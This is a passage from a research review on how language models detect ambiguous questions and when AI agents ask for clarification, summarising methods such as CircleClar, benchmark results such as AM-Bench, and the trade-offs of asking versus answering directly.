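The labels don't mean the same thing across the datasets, however. People labelled AmbigQA, but a language model labelled TriviaQA. NCQA consists of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, and has only 234 training examples. The lower scores could therefore come from poor labels, too little data or a different kind of ambiguity. The AmbigQA probe may also have learned patterns peculiar to that dataset.

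A probe can do well by learning the wording of questions rather than their ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suspect that this happened in an earlier study, which trained probes to tell original questions from clarified rewrites. The signal was strongest in the early layers, which mostly process individual words. Min and colleagues had found that annotators often clarified a question by adding a number such as a year, so a probe could identify many of the rewrites by detecting digits. Comparing ambiguous questions with questions that were clear from the start removes this clue, although it may leave others.

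### Whether ambiguity depends on the model

The methods so far treat ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that it also matters which readings a model can answer. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of valid answers the world ambiguity, which is two here. The model ambiguity is the number of those answers a particular model can give, which is one for a model that knows only the 2016 film.

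They also define a clarification as having exactly one answer, which must be valid for the original question. Two clarifications with the same answer count as the same, even if their wording differs. So each valid answer corresponds to one group of clarifications, provided that someone can express every reading in words.

Their method, CircleClar, uses this correspondence to estimate which answers a model knows:

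1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers.
2. For each answer, have the model write a clarified question that leads to it.
3. Have the model answer the clarified question several times, and keep the original answer only if it comes back reliably.

If no answers remain, the system should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask which reading the person means.

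CircleClar recovered the set of known answers better than three other methods in seven of twelve tests. Its advantage was clearest with small models. With GPT-5.5 on a cleaned set of 100 questions, clarification ensembling did better, with an average F1 of 77.9 against CircleClar's 68.9.

Most other ambiguity scores predicted whether a model knew at least two answers only about as well as guessing. This result counts against them less than it seems to, because the main test used only questions that AmbigQA already counts as ambiguous. Identifying which of those questions the model knows at least two answers to requires measuring its knowledge, which most of the scores weren't designed to do. The reference answers were also limited to those that a model could give reliably after a human-written clarification, a check much like CircleClar's third step.

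Model ambiguity helps choose among answers the model already has, but it can't replace world ambiguity. If a model can answer only for the 2016 film, it should answer "Scarlett Johansson" under CircleClar's rule, which is wrong for someone who meant the 1967 film. The model might still recognise that there are two films, and could then ask which one the person meant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer.

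### Whether models ask

A model that recognises ambiguity won't necessarily ask about it. When Su and Cardie gave the same ten models the questions to answer normally, the models almost always did so without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and less often when the prompt included Wikipedia passages. These were older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

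More recent agents differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran each for 100 sessions on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks. They ran each model in four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's tools and context. For each task, they compared complete instructions with versions that were ambiguous or lacked information about the goal, the context or the constraints on the agent's actions. The table gives the results for missing information.

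| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent can't be expected to follow a rule nobody gave it, so the last row partly reflects the design of the test. Missing constraints are also hard to notice, because the agents finished as many tasks without them as with complete instructions.

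In three of the harnesses, the agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of them. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did.

Nobody replied to the agents' requests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of a reply by assuming that an agent that asked would do as well as it did with complete instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

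Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions for three research agents, one of them based on GPT-5.4. In one question, for example, they replaced "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". The agents often failed to notice that information was missing, and even when they noticed, they often continued without asking for it. Their reports then met the original need less well, but the sources supported the claims about as often as before. Checking the citations would therefore not reveal that an agent had answered the wrong question.

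None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may ask more often.

### Useful questions and the cost of asking

A model that often asks for clarification must also ask useful questions. On programming tasks with one ambiguity, the best model in *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) asked the right question 30% of the time. With two ambiguities, no model asked about both more than 8% of the time. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompting alone made models either ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore train models on both when and what to ask.

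*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provided 5,653 ambiguous questions for training, each paired with a suitable clarifying question. A good test also has to include clear requests as well as ambiguous ones. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that methods that ask about vague instructions at similar rates can differ substantially in how well they judge whether a question is needed.

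Almost any request leaves something open. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating, along with practically endless other questions, but most people would rather get the picture than answer them.

Asking clarifying questions can save little time if the detector often flags clear questions as ambiguous. In Chen and colleagues' best test, on pictures with Gemma 3, the detector caught 70% of ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 26% of clear ones, at a threshold chosen on the same data. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, replying to a clarifying question takes one minute, and a wrong guess by the model wastes ten. The system would request clarification for about 70 ambiguous questions and 230 clear ones, and the replies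 would take 300 minutes. If the model would otherwise have guessed wrong on half of those 70, asking would save 350 minutes. The net gain is 50 minutes, and it would disappear if each reply took 70 seconds.

A system can answer the question under each plausible reading, or state which reading it has assumed, instead of asking the user to clarify. The AmbigQA task requires a list of readings with their answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better on ambiguous questions when it reasoned and answered directly than with any tested method that let it ask first.
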